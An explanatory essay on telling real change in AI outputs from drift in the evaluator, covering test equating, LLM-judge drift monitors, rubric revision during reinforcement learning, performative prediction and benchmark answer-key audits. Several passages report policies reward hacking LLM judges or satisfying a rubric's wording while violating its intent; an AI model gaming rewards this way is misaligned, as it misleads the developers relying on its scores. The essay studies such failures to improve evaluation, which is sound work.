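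One solution is to average the results from the two orders, which here attributes 0.3 points of the change to the essays and 0.3 to the scheme. This weights both orders equally, and the two averages always add up to the total change.

Economists have long dealt with the same problem when they separate a rise in prices from a change in what people buy. Suppose a household buys 10 kilograms of beef at $10 per kilogram and 10 of chicken at $5, for $150. The next year beef costs $20 and chicken still costs $5, so the household buys 4 kilograms of beef and 20 of chicken for $180. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket in both years, which rises from $150 to $250, or 67%. The Paasche index compares the cost of the new basket in both years, which rises from $140 to $180, or 29%. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of 1.67 × 1.29, or a rise of 46%.

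In a price index, prices correspond to the standard and baskets to the outputs. The Laspeyres index is like marking the first batch of outputs under both schemes, and the Paasche index is like marking the second batch under both. Fisher's index takes the geometric mean of the two because they are ratios, but differences between scores call for an ordinary average.

The precedent supports averaging as a reasonable convention, but the average can hide what an evaluator most needs to know. "Half the rise came from the essays" is a poor description of a batch that improved a lot in citations and hardly at all in anything else. Publishing all four cells, with the average as a summary, is better. The number of cells also doubles with each additional factor. If a school changed both its rubric and its judge, separating the effects of rubric, judge and essays would take eight cells, with six orders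 to average.

### Common items in educational tests

Examination boards can't reuse a whole paper every year, because students would learn the questions. They write new versions, called forms, and use equating to put the scores from different forms on one scale. One method is to repeat some questions, called common items, across forms. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the common items but worse on the rest, the rest of this year's form was probably harder than last year's, and the board can adjust this year's scores upwards.

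The common items anchor the difficulty of the test, and the method assumes that their own difficulty stays the same. *Chapter 9 Equating Tests. Part 2* describes an item whose difficulty changes between two tests as essentially a different item, so the board can't use it to equate them. The review *A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (2010) lists causes of such changes, including what teachers emphasise, the wording of an item, its position in the test and whether students have seen it before.

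A few faulty items can affect everybody's score. Testing organisations often measure difficulty in logits. On this scale, a student whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a student one logit above it has a 73% chance. Suppose four of a test's 20 common items leak and each becomes one logit easier. The average common item is then 0.2 logits easier. If the new students are no better than the old ones, the board will wrongly conclude that they are 0.2 logits more able and that the new questions are 0.2 logits harder than they really are, which raises every student's score, including the scores of those who never saw the leaked items.

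Boards try to find items that have drifted and stop using them as anchors. *How much item drift is too much?* describes a rule of thumb that tolerates changes of up to half a logit. The rule goes back to work in the 1970s showing that random changes below this size do little harm. Random changes largely cancel out, but if all 20 items became 0.3 logits easier, each would pass the check and the whole scale would be wrong by 0.3. The same source warns that a board that has to drop 60% of its common items may wonder whether it has dropped the right ones.

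ACT, an American testing organisation, compared five ways of finding drifting items in *Finding Stability Detecting Unstable Item Parameters in IRT Equating* (2022). Two of them, ACT's existing practice and the Delta method, gave similarly low equating error while removing few items. ACT's practice flags items whose estimates are unusual compared with past changes, and the Delta method flags items that students answer correctly more or less often than expected. ACT could check the results because it also equates by giving an old form and new forms to random groups of students. These groups should be equally able, so any difference between their scores comes from the forms. Without such a check, a board that sees every common item become easier can't tell whether the items have drifted or the students have improved.

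AI researchers can do the reverse and use the test-takers as the anchors. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question in a benchmark, so the researchers can analyse the questions in batches and use the models to link them. An open-weight model suits this better than a student because it can take another test years later without having learned anything in between. But it takes enough models to detect a change in the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven AI systems' results on two editions of a measure of the length of task a system can complete. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large in the new edition (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so adding a constant would not align the two. With seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only stretches in the scale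 of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems with similar noise and spread.

### Has the system become worse, or the judge harsher?

A company may use an LLM judge to continuously score its chatbot's answers. If the scores fall, the chatbot may have become worse or the judge harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell, as the scores come in, which one changed.

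In the main part of the monitor, a cheap LLM judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of them. The monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen for some topic. The second part uses 200 anchor answers that people rated before monitoring began. After every fifth new answer, the stronger judge scores a random anchor, and the monitor records the gap between this score and the original human rating. A worse chatbot can't affect the gap, because the anchors and their human ratings never change.

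An ordinary test for whether the gap has changed, set to a 5% false alarm rate, keeps that rate only when run once. Li reran such a test after every new anchor score, which Li says is how companies usually do it, and it raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's test works like a series of bets against the judge staying the same. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after every anchor by

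1 + λ(q − g)

where g is the latest gap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. This bet pays off if the judge has become harsher, and a second bet with the sign reversed pays off if it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no way of betting makes a profit on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth will ever reach 100 to 1%. With five qualities to score and two directions for each, there are ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitoring lasts.

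If the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05, and with λ = 1 the wealth grows by 5% per anchor. The wealth passes 100 after 95 anchors, when the chatbot has given 475 answers.

Li's monitor then compares the two alarms. If only the main alarm goes off, the monitor waits for a set number of further answers, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm stays silent throughout the window, the monitor attributes the change to the system. If the anchor alarm goes off before the window closes, or without any main alarm, it attributes the change to the judge. The wait is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers and may set off the main alarm first.

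Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated on five qualities, and on a set of summaries called TL;DR with ratings on four. Each test was a simulated stream of 1,200 items with any change at item 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition. To make the judge harsher, Li told the same model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by between 0.04 and 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 qualities, and by between 0.10 and 0.23 on TL;DR. These are the verdicts with a guard window of 300 items:

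| What changed | HelpSteer2: no alarm | HelpSteer2: system | HelpSteer2: judge | TL;DR: no alarm | TL;DR: system | TL;DR: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 41 | 2 | 2 | 56 | 2 |
| Judge | 0 | 3 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The monitor wrongly flagged the judge in about 3% of the streams where the judge had not changed. When the judge had changed, the monitor wrongly flagged the system in 10 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and none of the 120 TL;DR streams. (Li's abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results cover only 120.) Narrowing the window to 50 items raised the HelpSteer2 errors from 10 to 29. The monitor was weaker at its original job of detecting real declines, missing 17 of 60 on HelpSteer2.

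Li also replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li calls this a silent version bump, though the replacement is a smaller model from another line. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by up to 0.07 points, and the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams. In a separate comparison that excludes alarms raised before the change, the HelpSteer2 figure is 97%, so two of the 60 were apparently false alarms that happened to identify the right cause. The monitor never attributed this change to the system, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises scores.

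These results depend on having many anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the monitor detected the lenient judge in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. When the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25 points, the monitor with the same anchor supply and the narrow window wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams. The main alarm went off long before the anchors had produced enough evidence. The recommended arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

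When both the system and the judge have changed, the monitor counts "judge" as the right answer. Li sensibly reasons that nobody should trust the main alarm until someone has recalibrated the judge. But a company that reads the verdict as an all-clear for its chatbot would miss a real decline in every such case.

The simulations were also simpler than real monitoring. Li drew all scores from a stored set, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, so the starting gap is only an estimate and the 10% guarantee is weaker. Every simulated change to the judge was sudden and affected all topics, whereas a standard that shifts in response to outputs may move gradually, or only for the kind of output that prompted the shift. Because the test tracks the average gap, a judge like Gemma 4, stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong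 work, could change a great deal while the average barely moved. As with any rescoring, the result doesn't show why the judge changed, so it can't distinguish an output-driven shift from external drift.

### Recalibrating against today's raters

Li's method relies on the human ratings staying fixed, and Li recommends collecting new ones from time to time in case the meaning of the rubric has changed. Many evaluators go further and regularly adjust an LLM judge to match current raters, which can make the judge much more useful. Sunkavalli found that using 100 human-scored essays to adjust each judge's average reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passed on the human score but failed on one severe judge's score, and the adjustment cut this to 10%.

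But "error" here means disagreement with the human scores, and the people who give them may have shifted too. Let J be the judge's average score for the anchors and H the raters' average. Comparing the judge with current raters at both dates measures

[J_(t+1) − H_(t+1)] − [J_t − H_t] = (change in J) − (change in H)

Comparing the judge with the raters can't detect a shift that they share. Suppose both gave the anchors 6.0 last year and have since become half a point more generous. Both now give the anchors 6.5, so the check detects no shift. If scores for new outputs have also risen from 6.0 to 6.5, the evaluator will report an improvement, even though those outputs would still score 6.0 under the old standard.

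Recalibration can move a standard that had not changed. Suppose the judge still applies last year's standard and gives the anchors 6.0, but the raters have become more generous and now give them 6.5. An evaluator who treats the raters as correct will add half a point to all the judge's scores, building the raters' new generosity into them.

The standards of raters and an automated judge can shift together for several reasons. Both assess the same outputs, and developers may train the judge on the raters' latest scores. Raters who see the judge's verdicts may also pick up its biases, just as participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment picked up an AI system's biases. Agreement between raters and the judge is therefore weak evidence that either standard has stayed the same.

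An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping the original ratings when collecting new ones for the same anchors. The difference between the old and new ratings measures how far the raters' standard has moved, provided they don't remember the anchors and any new raters are comparable with the old. In the first example, the old ratings would show that the judge's scores and the raters' scores had both risen by 0.5. The evaluator might still prefer the new standard, perhaps because the raters now notice a merit they used to overlook, but would know that the change of standard had raised the outputs' score from 6.0 to 6.5.

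## Updating learned evaluators and rubrics during training

A frozen evaluator keeps scores comparable over time, but it may not stay useful as a reward. Over thousands of training steps, a policy's outputs can become very different from those its developers had seen when they built the evaluator. Many developers therefore update the evaluator during training, using the policy's latest outputs. Because the evaluator then changes by design, they have to find out whether the policy has improved or only the evaluator has changed.

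### How a fixed evaluator fails

A reward model that favours length may work well enough on answers similar to the human-judged answers it was trained on. Suppose those ran from 50 to 300 words. If training then pushes the policy towards 900-word answers, the reward model keeps adding points for length, even if the last 600 words are padding.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies against LLM judges and scored the results with a separate judge, treated as the gold standard. All the policies eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from their training judges. When the training judge scored outputs without reasoning first, the separate judge's scores revealed severe reward hacking.

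A rubric can fail in another way, by becoming too easy. Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. The advantage of answer j is

A_j = (R_j − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where R_j is its reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth two points each, and all four sampled answers get 6 out of 6. Every advantage is then (6 − 6)/(0 + ε) = 0, and the reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, however much the answers differ in ways the rubric omits.

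A criterion that every answer fully satisfies, called a saturated criterion, does not help distinguish between answers. If it is worth two points, it adds two points to every answer's score and to the average, so each answer's difference from the average stays the same.

### Refitting a reward model in rounds

When a reward model is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, developers can correct it with new judgements. They sample answers from the current policy, have people compare them, refit the reward model and resume training. For example, raters might compare 900-word answers with 250-word ones and often prefer the shorter. The refitted model would then stop rewarding length beyond some point. The policy may go on to exploit another flaw, such as high scores for confident language, so developers usually need more than one round.

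Developers also have to decide whether to keep the old comparisons. If they refit only to the newest answers, the reward model may lose its ability to detect faults that the policy stopped producing long ago, and the policy can return to them. Co-evolving pursuers can lose old skills in the same way. Keeping the old comparisons protects against this loss but mixes judgements from different dates, when the raters may have had different standards.

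If the raters' standard hasn't changed, each refit brings the reward model closer to a fixed target. If they have grown used to the policy's style, the refit builds their new taste into the reward, so the policy has influenced its own reward function. Either way, a reward of 6.4 after a refit is not comparable with one of 8.1 before it unless the developers score some of the same answers with both models.

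### Replacing the criteria that every answer satisfies

Developers can update a rubric more selectively, because each criterion has its own score. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a small language model to write video scripts from short creative requests. For each request, GPT-5.4 wrote an initial rubric of three to eight criteria after comparing scripts from the untrained model. Training then repeated these steps:

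1. The policy writes eight scripts for a request, and an LLM judge gives each script a whole-number score on every criterion.
2. The program finds the saturated criteria, those on which all eight scripts got full marks. It keeps any criterion on which all eight did equally badly, because the policy may still have to learn that requirement.
3. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three saturated criteria. Each replacement describes a difference in quality among the eight scripts that the remaining criteria miss, and has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces.
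4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the replacements. All the other scores stand.
5. The policy trains on the combined scores, and the program saves the revised rubric for the next time the request comes up.

If U is the set of replaced criteria, s′ a score on a replacement, s a score on a retained criterion and m a criterion's maximum, the reward of script i is

r_i = (Σ_(j in U) s′_ij + Σ_(j not in U) s_ij) / Σ_j m_j

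In one case, eight scripts written for a request about a ghost all got full marks for including the required elements. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script kept full marks because its final reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The method restores the signal in the earlier example. Suppose the program replaces one of the three saturated criteria, and the four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0 on the new one. Their totals become 6, 5, 5 and 4, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The average reward falls from 6 to 5 although the answers are the same, so the output term is 0 and the standard term is −1.

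Since the training reward can't show progress under such a rubric, Tian and colleagues measured quality with twelve fixed metrics. GPT-5.4 applied them to scripts for 596 requests drawn from videos not used in training. The researchers also compared three kinds of replacement. A positive criterion rewards a desired quality, a negative one penalises a flaw seen in the scripts, and a mixed revision may use both.

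| Rubric used in training | Average score out of 100 | Revisions that restored score differences | Replacements later saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.66 | – | – |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 | – | – |
| Positive replacements | 73.96 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixed replacements | 74.63 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Negative replacements | 75.80 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Negative replacements also did better on identical scripts. In 1,371 revisions that contained both positive and negative criteria, scores on the negative criteria had 19.4% more variance. One likely reason is that a negative criterion is based on a flaw visible in at least one script.

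The gain of 3.82 points over fixed rubrics needs checking with other judges, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the final scripts. Training on more of its criteria could teach a policy to write scripts that GPT-5.4 scores highly without making them better. In blind comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred scripts from the policy trained with negative replacements. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts and favoured the adaptive rubric in 38 and the fixed one in 13, with nine ties or split votes. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives the adaptive rubric a win rate of 70.8% (95% interval 60.0% to 80.8%). This is good evidence that the scripts improved, although the students were not professional screenwriters. The gains on two other benchmarks were smaller, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 for writing and from 4.15 to 4.26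 out of 5 for general tasks, with one training run per method.

Another experiment isolated the effect of a single rubric revision. For each of three types of video, the researchers took a policy partway through training with a rubric shared by all requests, then trained it for 20 more steps with the old rubric and, separately, with a revised one. The revised rubric's average advantage on the fixed metrics grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. Both branches started from the same policy and saw the same data in the same order, so the revision is the likely cause of the advantage.

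### What a small sample can miss

Whether a criterion looks saturated depends on how many answers the policy samples. If one answer in eight falls short, a random four of the eight will miss it half the time. When Tian and colleagues drew smaller groups from their own sets of eight, every answer received full marks in 13.2% of groups of four and 4.7% of groups of six, even though an answer left out had scored lower.

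Results from only eight scripts can also be misleading. The researchers later sampled new scripts for 939 requests whose rubrics had changed, and scored them on the discarded criteria. At the end of the first pass through the data, all eight scripts got full marks on these criteria in only 56.0% of the new groups. By the end of training, this had risen to 66.3%, and 90.4% of individual scripts got full marks.

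Part of the initial drop from 100% is a selection effect, because the program discarded these criteria just after a batch that happened to satisfy them. The policy may also have met the requirements less often once they stopped earning reward. Tian and colleagues conclude that it still largely met the old requirements, which is fair for storytelling. But nearly one script in ten still lost marks, which would be too many for a safety requirement. Developers should keep a safety criterion permanently, even if it contributes nothing to most updates.

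Negative replacements raised the number of calls to the judge and the rubric writer by only 7.8%, from 85,504 to 92,176.

### Adding criteria instead of replacing them

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) keeps the whole original rubric and adds to it. At each training step, an LLM compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. Eight pairs of answers typically yield about eight criteria once duplicates are removed.

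In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn these points. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Neither addition affects the score until someone compares the answers and writes a criterion for it.

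Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of everything that matters, and the rubric contains only some of it. They prove that the resulting error in the training gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where the first factor measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each correct addition lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that everything already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, so it does not cover the harm from adding a bad criterion.

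The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares its answers with a reference model's, from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. After a correction for length, the rise was only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. On held-out questions, where the researchers scored answers with fixed human-written rubrics, the model's score rose from 61.0 to 63.2. An alternative that derived criteria from single answers reached 62.9, so comparing pairs made little difference on that test.

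RLER, the method behind the research agent DR Tulu, falls between these two approaches. According to Tian and colleagues, it always keeps the initial criteria and manages a separate pool of evolving ones. In their adaptation for scripts, the program generates up to five new criteria each time it visits a request and keeps at most five evolving criteria for the next visit, choosing those whose scores vary most. This version scored 70.37, below the 71.98 of fixed rubrics. The result is weak evidence about RLER on research tasks, because Tian and colleagues developed a competing method and adapted RLER to a different problem.

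| Method | When it writes criteria | What happens to existing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| *RARE* | When every current answer fully satisfies a criterion | It may replace saturated ones, including original ones, and keeps the rest |
| Online elicitation | At every step | It keeps the original ones and rebuilds the additions |
| RLER, as adapted | At every visit to a request | It keeps the original ones and drops additions that vary little |

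All three methods look for criteria that separate the current answers, but a criterion can do that without being valid. If a judge effectively awarded 0 or 2 points for "depth" at random, the scores would vary widely, so a filter based on variation would keep the criterion and the policy would train on noise. Like the rubric revisions for spreadsheet tasks described earlier, these methods also miss faults that all the answers share, because comparing answers doesn't reveal them. Rezaei and colleagues even instruct their LLM not to draw on its own knowledge for criteria unrelated to the two answers.

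### Semantic drift and how to measure it

A criterion's effect may change even if nobody rewrites it. Shan and Shao (2026) call this semantic drift in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, and suggest three causes. It resembles the way human graders reinterpret their criteria. First, the policy's answers change, and "factual accuracy" means something different among mostly correct answers than among mostly wrong ones. Second, the policy may learn to satisfy a criterion's wording while violating its intention. Third, the evaluator's scoring may change because developers keep training it.

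They propose to measure the drift of a criterion c at training step t as

Drift(c, t) = 1 − corr(s_t, s_0)

where s_0 and s_t are the scores that the criterion gives to the same set of reference answers at the start and at step t. If the drift passes a threshold, the developers regenerate the rubric or have people audit it. Shan and Shao acknowledge that the measure still needs empirical validation.

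The formula doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. Suppose four reference answers first score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and later score 1, 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is 1 and the measured drift is 0, although every answer has lost a point. This doesn't affect GRPO, which uses only differences within a group, but it would mislead anyone who compares scores over time or applies a pass mark. Reporting the average change as well would solve this. If all the reference answers get full marks at either date, the correlation is undefined, so the formula can't measure drift in a saturated criterion. An inconsistent judge also produces apparent drift. If two runs of an unchanged judge have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives a drift of 0.2.

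The measure also detects only one of the three causes, a change in the evaluator's scoring. If the judge and the wording both stay frozen, the reference answers keep their scores (apart from noise) whatever the policy has learned to do. The measure would therefore miss changes in the policy's answers and gaming of the wording.

Shan and Shao take their direct evidence of semantic drift from *EvoLM* (2026), which alternates between training a policy and training a rubric generator. The generator moved from vague criteria, such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy", to specific ones, such as requiring the answer 144, derived from a perimeter of 48. This shows that rubrics can become more precise as a policy changes. But because the wording also changed, the example is a revision of the rubric and does not fit Shan and Shao's own definition of drift.

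### Does repeated refitting settle down?

When developers refit an evaluator to outputs that the evaluator has helped to shape, each refit changes the data for the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of this kind of loop. A bank that considers a customer likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The authors write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a piece of data z. Retraining then means

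θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is tested on the data it would produce.

Suppose an evaluator has one parameter s, the ideal length of an answer in hundreds of words. In each round, developers train a policy against the evaluator, raters pick the best new answers, and the developers reset s to the average length of those picks. The raters like moderate lengths but can choose only from what the policy has written, so the average depends on s. Suppose it is 2 + 0.5s. If the evaluator starts at 200 words, it moves to 300, 350, 375 and 387.5. Each round halves the remaining distance to 400, where the evaluator settles because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

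Now suppose the policy responds more strongly and the average is 2 + 1.2s. From the same start, the evaluator moves to 440 words, then 728, about 1,074 and about 1,488. The only value that an update would leave unchanged is −10, or minus 1,000 words, and the evaluator's distance from it grows by a factor of 1.2 each round.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

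ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises away from the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so they converge if this ratio is below 1. For the squared error (z − s)², γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. A response of 0.5 satisfies this condition, but a response of 1.2 does not. If the condition isn't met, retraining may or may not converge.

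Stable and optimal models can differ. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a model predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θ, and this prediction causes the true probability to become 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable value is θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal value is θ = 1/3, where the model predicts 83% and the event happens only 77% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is less accurate as a probability, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

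Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is sharply curved. Stability is also much easier to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that developers can confirm a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the data that model would produce.

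### Stability without a weak response

Some loops have no stable model. For example, if the data are always 1 when the model's parameter θ is below one half and always 0 otherwise, a model refitted to the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by allowing a random mixture of models. Their result applies to "no-regret" algorithms. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data. The algorithm is no-regret if this difference grows more slowly than T. They prove that if developers choose uniformly at random from the T models such an algorithm produced, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T. This means that no single model could do better on average than the mixture by more than this amount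 on the data that the mixture produces.

The theorem holds regardless of how strongly or smoothly the data respond, so it does not require ε < γ/β. For strongly curved losses, refitting to all past data instead of only the latest gives a bound proportional to (log T + 1)/T. If the constant is 1, the bound is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. In the alternating example, the models refitted this way approach one half.

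However, the theorem guarantees convergence only for the mixture of models, so it doesn't cover developers who deploy only the newest evaluator. They would have to keep the old evaluators and draw from them at random. The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo analyse also need losses with a simple bowl-like shape, which the losses used to train neural networks generally lack.

Even a perfectly stable evaluator may be wrong. The evaluator that settles at 400 words is consistent with the answers it has produced, but readers might be best served by 150 words. Repeated refitting can't reveal this if the policy no longer writes such short answers. The runaway evaluator could become stable too. If the software cuts every answer off at 2,000 words, the evaluator's preferred length rises to 2,000 and stays there, because raters then see only answers of that length. A bank at least learns which customers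 defaulted, whereas developers who refit a reward model learn only which of the available answers raters preferred. To test whether 400 words is right, the developers therefore have to obtain shorter answers elsewhere.

### Training the judge and the policy together

*EvoLM* alternates between training the policy for a fixed number of steps and training the rubric generator on pairs of the policy's recent answers. Each stays frozen while the other trains. A separate judge applies the rubrics and is never updated, so any improvement in the training signal must come from the rubrics.

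*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) followed this scheme with an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. The rubrics improved in quality, but their rewards did not become more informative. The share of answer groups with identical rewards was between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. According to the paper, identical rewards can mean either that the rubric is too coarse to distinguish the answers or that the policy's answers have become alike. Only the first problem calls for revising the rubric, so developers should read some of the answers first.

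Some developers also train the judge. *J-Zero* (2026) keeps adapting its judge to the latest policy and tests every version on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The judge's accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style. So the judge did not simply learn to reward elaborate writing, a common fear about such training. But the RM-Bench pairs did not come from the policy being trained, so the test can't show whether the judge has missed a new fault in that policy's answers.

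Replacing an evaluator during training can make a failure harder to diagnose. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers replaced their evaluator with the current version of the model being trained, expecting it to better judge how usable the model's tools were. The average test score fell from 5.44 to 5.26 out of 8, and the training run collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse mainly to a rise in failures at an earlier stage of the task, and recommend monitoring the evaluator at every swap so that a worse evaluator isn't mistaken for a worse policy. Scoring the same stored tools with the old and new evaluators would directly distinguish the two.

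A judge that was not used in training provides a further check, especially if it comes from a different developer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes such a check for a policy trained to act as a caregiver. The policy and its training judge were both Qwen models, so the policy might have learned phrases and sentence lengths that Qwen models favour. For each component of the reward, the check compares the training judge's scores with a DeepSeek model's scores on the same conversations.

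Agreement between judges is still limited evidence, because both may have the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also did well with the separate gold-standard judge. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The paper suggests that the policies had discovered effective strategies for earning high rewards. The rise in scores is consistent with either better writing or a way of impressing LLM judges in general.

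When part of a task has an exact answer, developers can check that part without relying on a judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. Part of the reward comes from a fixed program that tests for correctness, and the rest comes from an LLM judge. If the judge's scores keep rising while the program's stay flat, developers have reason to suspect the judge. But the program can check only criteria that someone has specified exactly, so judges are still needed to assess the quality of an explanation or a story.

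## Benchmarks revised after the results are in

A program that checks exact answers is only as reliable as its answer key. This matters most for benchmarks, the published sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Publishers often revise a benchmark after seeing how models perform on it. They may correct faulty tasks, replace tasks that have become too easy, change how they count certain results, or refit the curve that converts results into an overall score. Any of these revisions can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

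### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. It scores one point if the answer matches the answer key and none otherwise, so a correct answer scores nothing if the key is wrong.

Epoch AI released a second version of its FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 benchmark on 12 June 2026. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the 350 in the first version. In an earlier analysis, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. If correct answers to all 147 corrected or removed problems were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 58% on the first version.

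Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) attributes the new version to an audit that found "small but critical errors". It reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed similar. Removing wrong answers from a key should raise scores, and the similar ranking suggests that the errors had lowered most models' scores by about the same amount.

The changelog has no explanation of how the auditors found the errors. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, describes a systematic review with help from AI, but its account is second-hand and doesn't make clear whether the auditors checked every problem with equal care or concentrated on those where models disagreed with the answer key. If they concentrated on disagreements, the models' outputs influenced the revision. The revision was still justified, because the answers it corrected were wrong, but the auditors would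 have been likely to miss problems where a model had made the same mistake as the problem's author and received a point for it.

### What an audit of failures leaves out

OpenAI concentrated on failures when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change fixes the fault without breaking anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500 for the Verified set.

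OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the new audit was prompted by the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

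They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests called a new function by a name that the description never mentions, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for something outside the description, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covers only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

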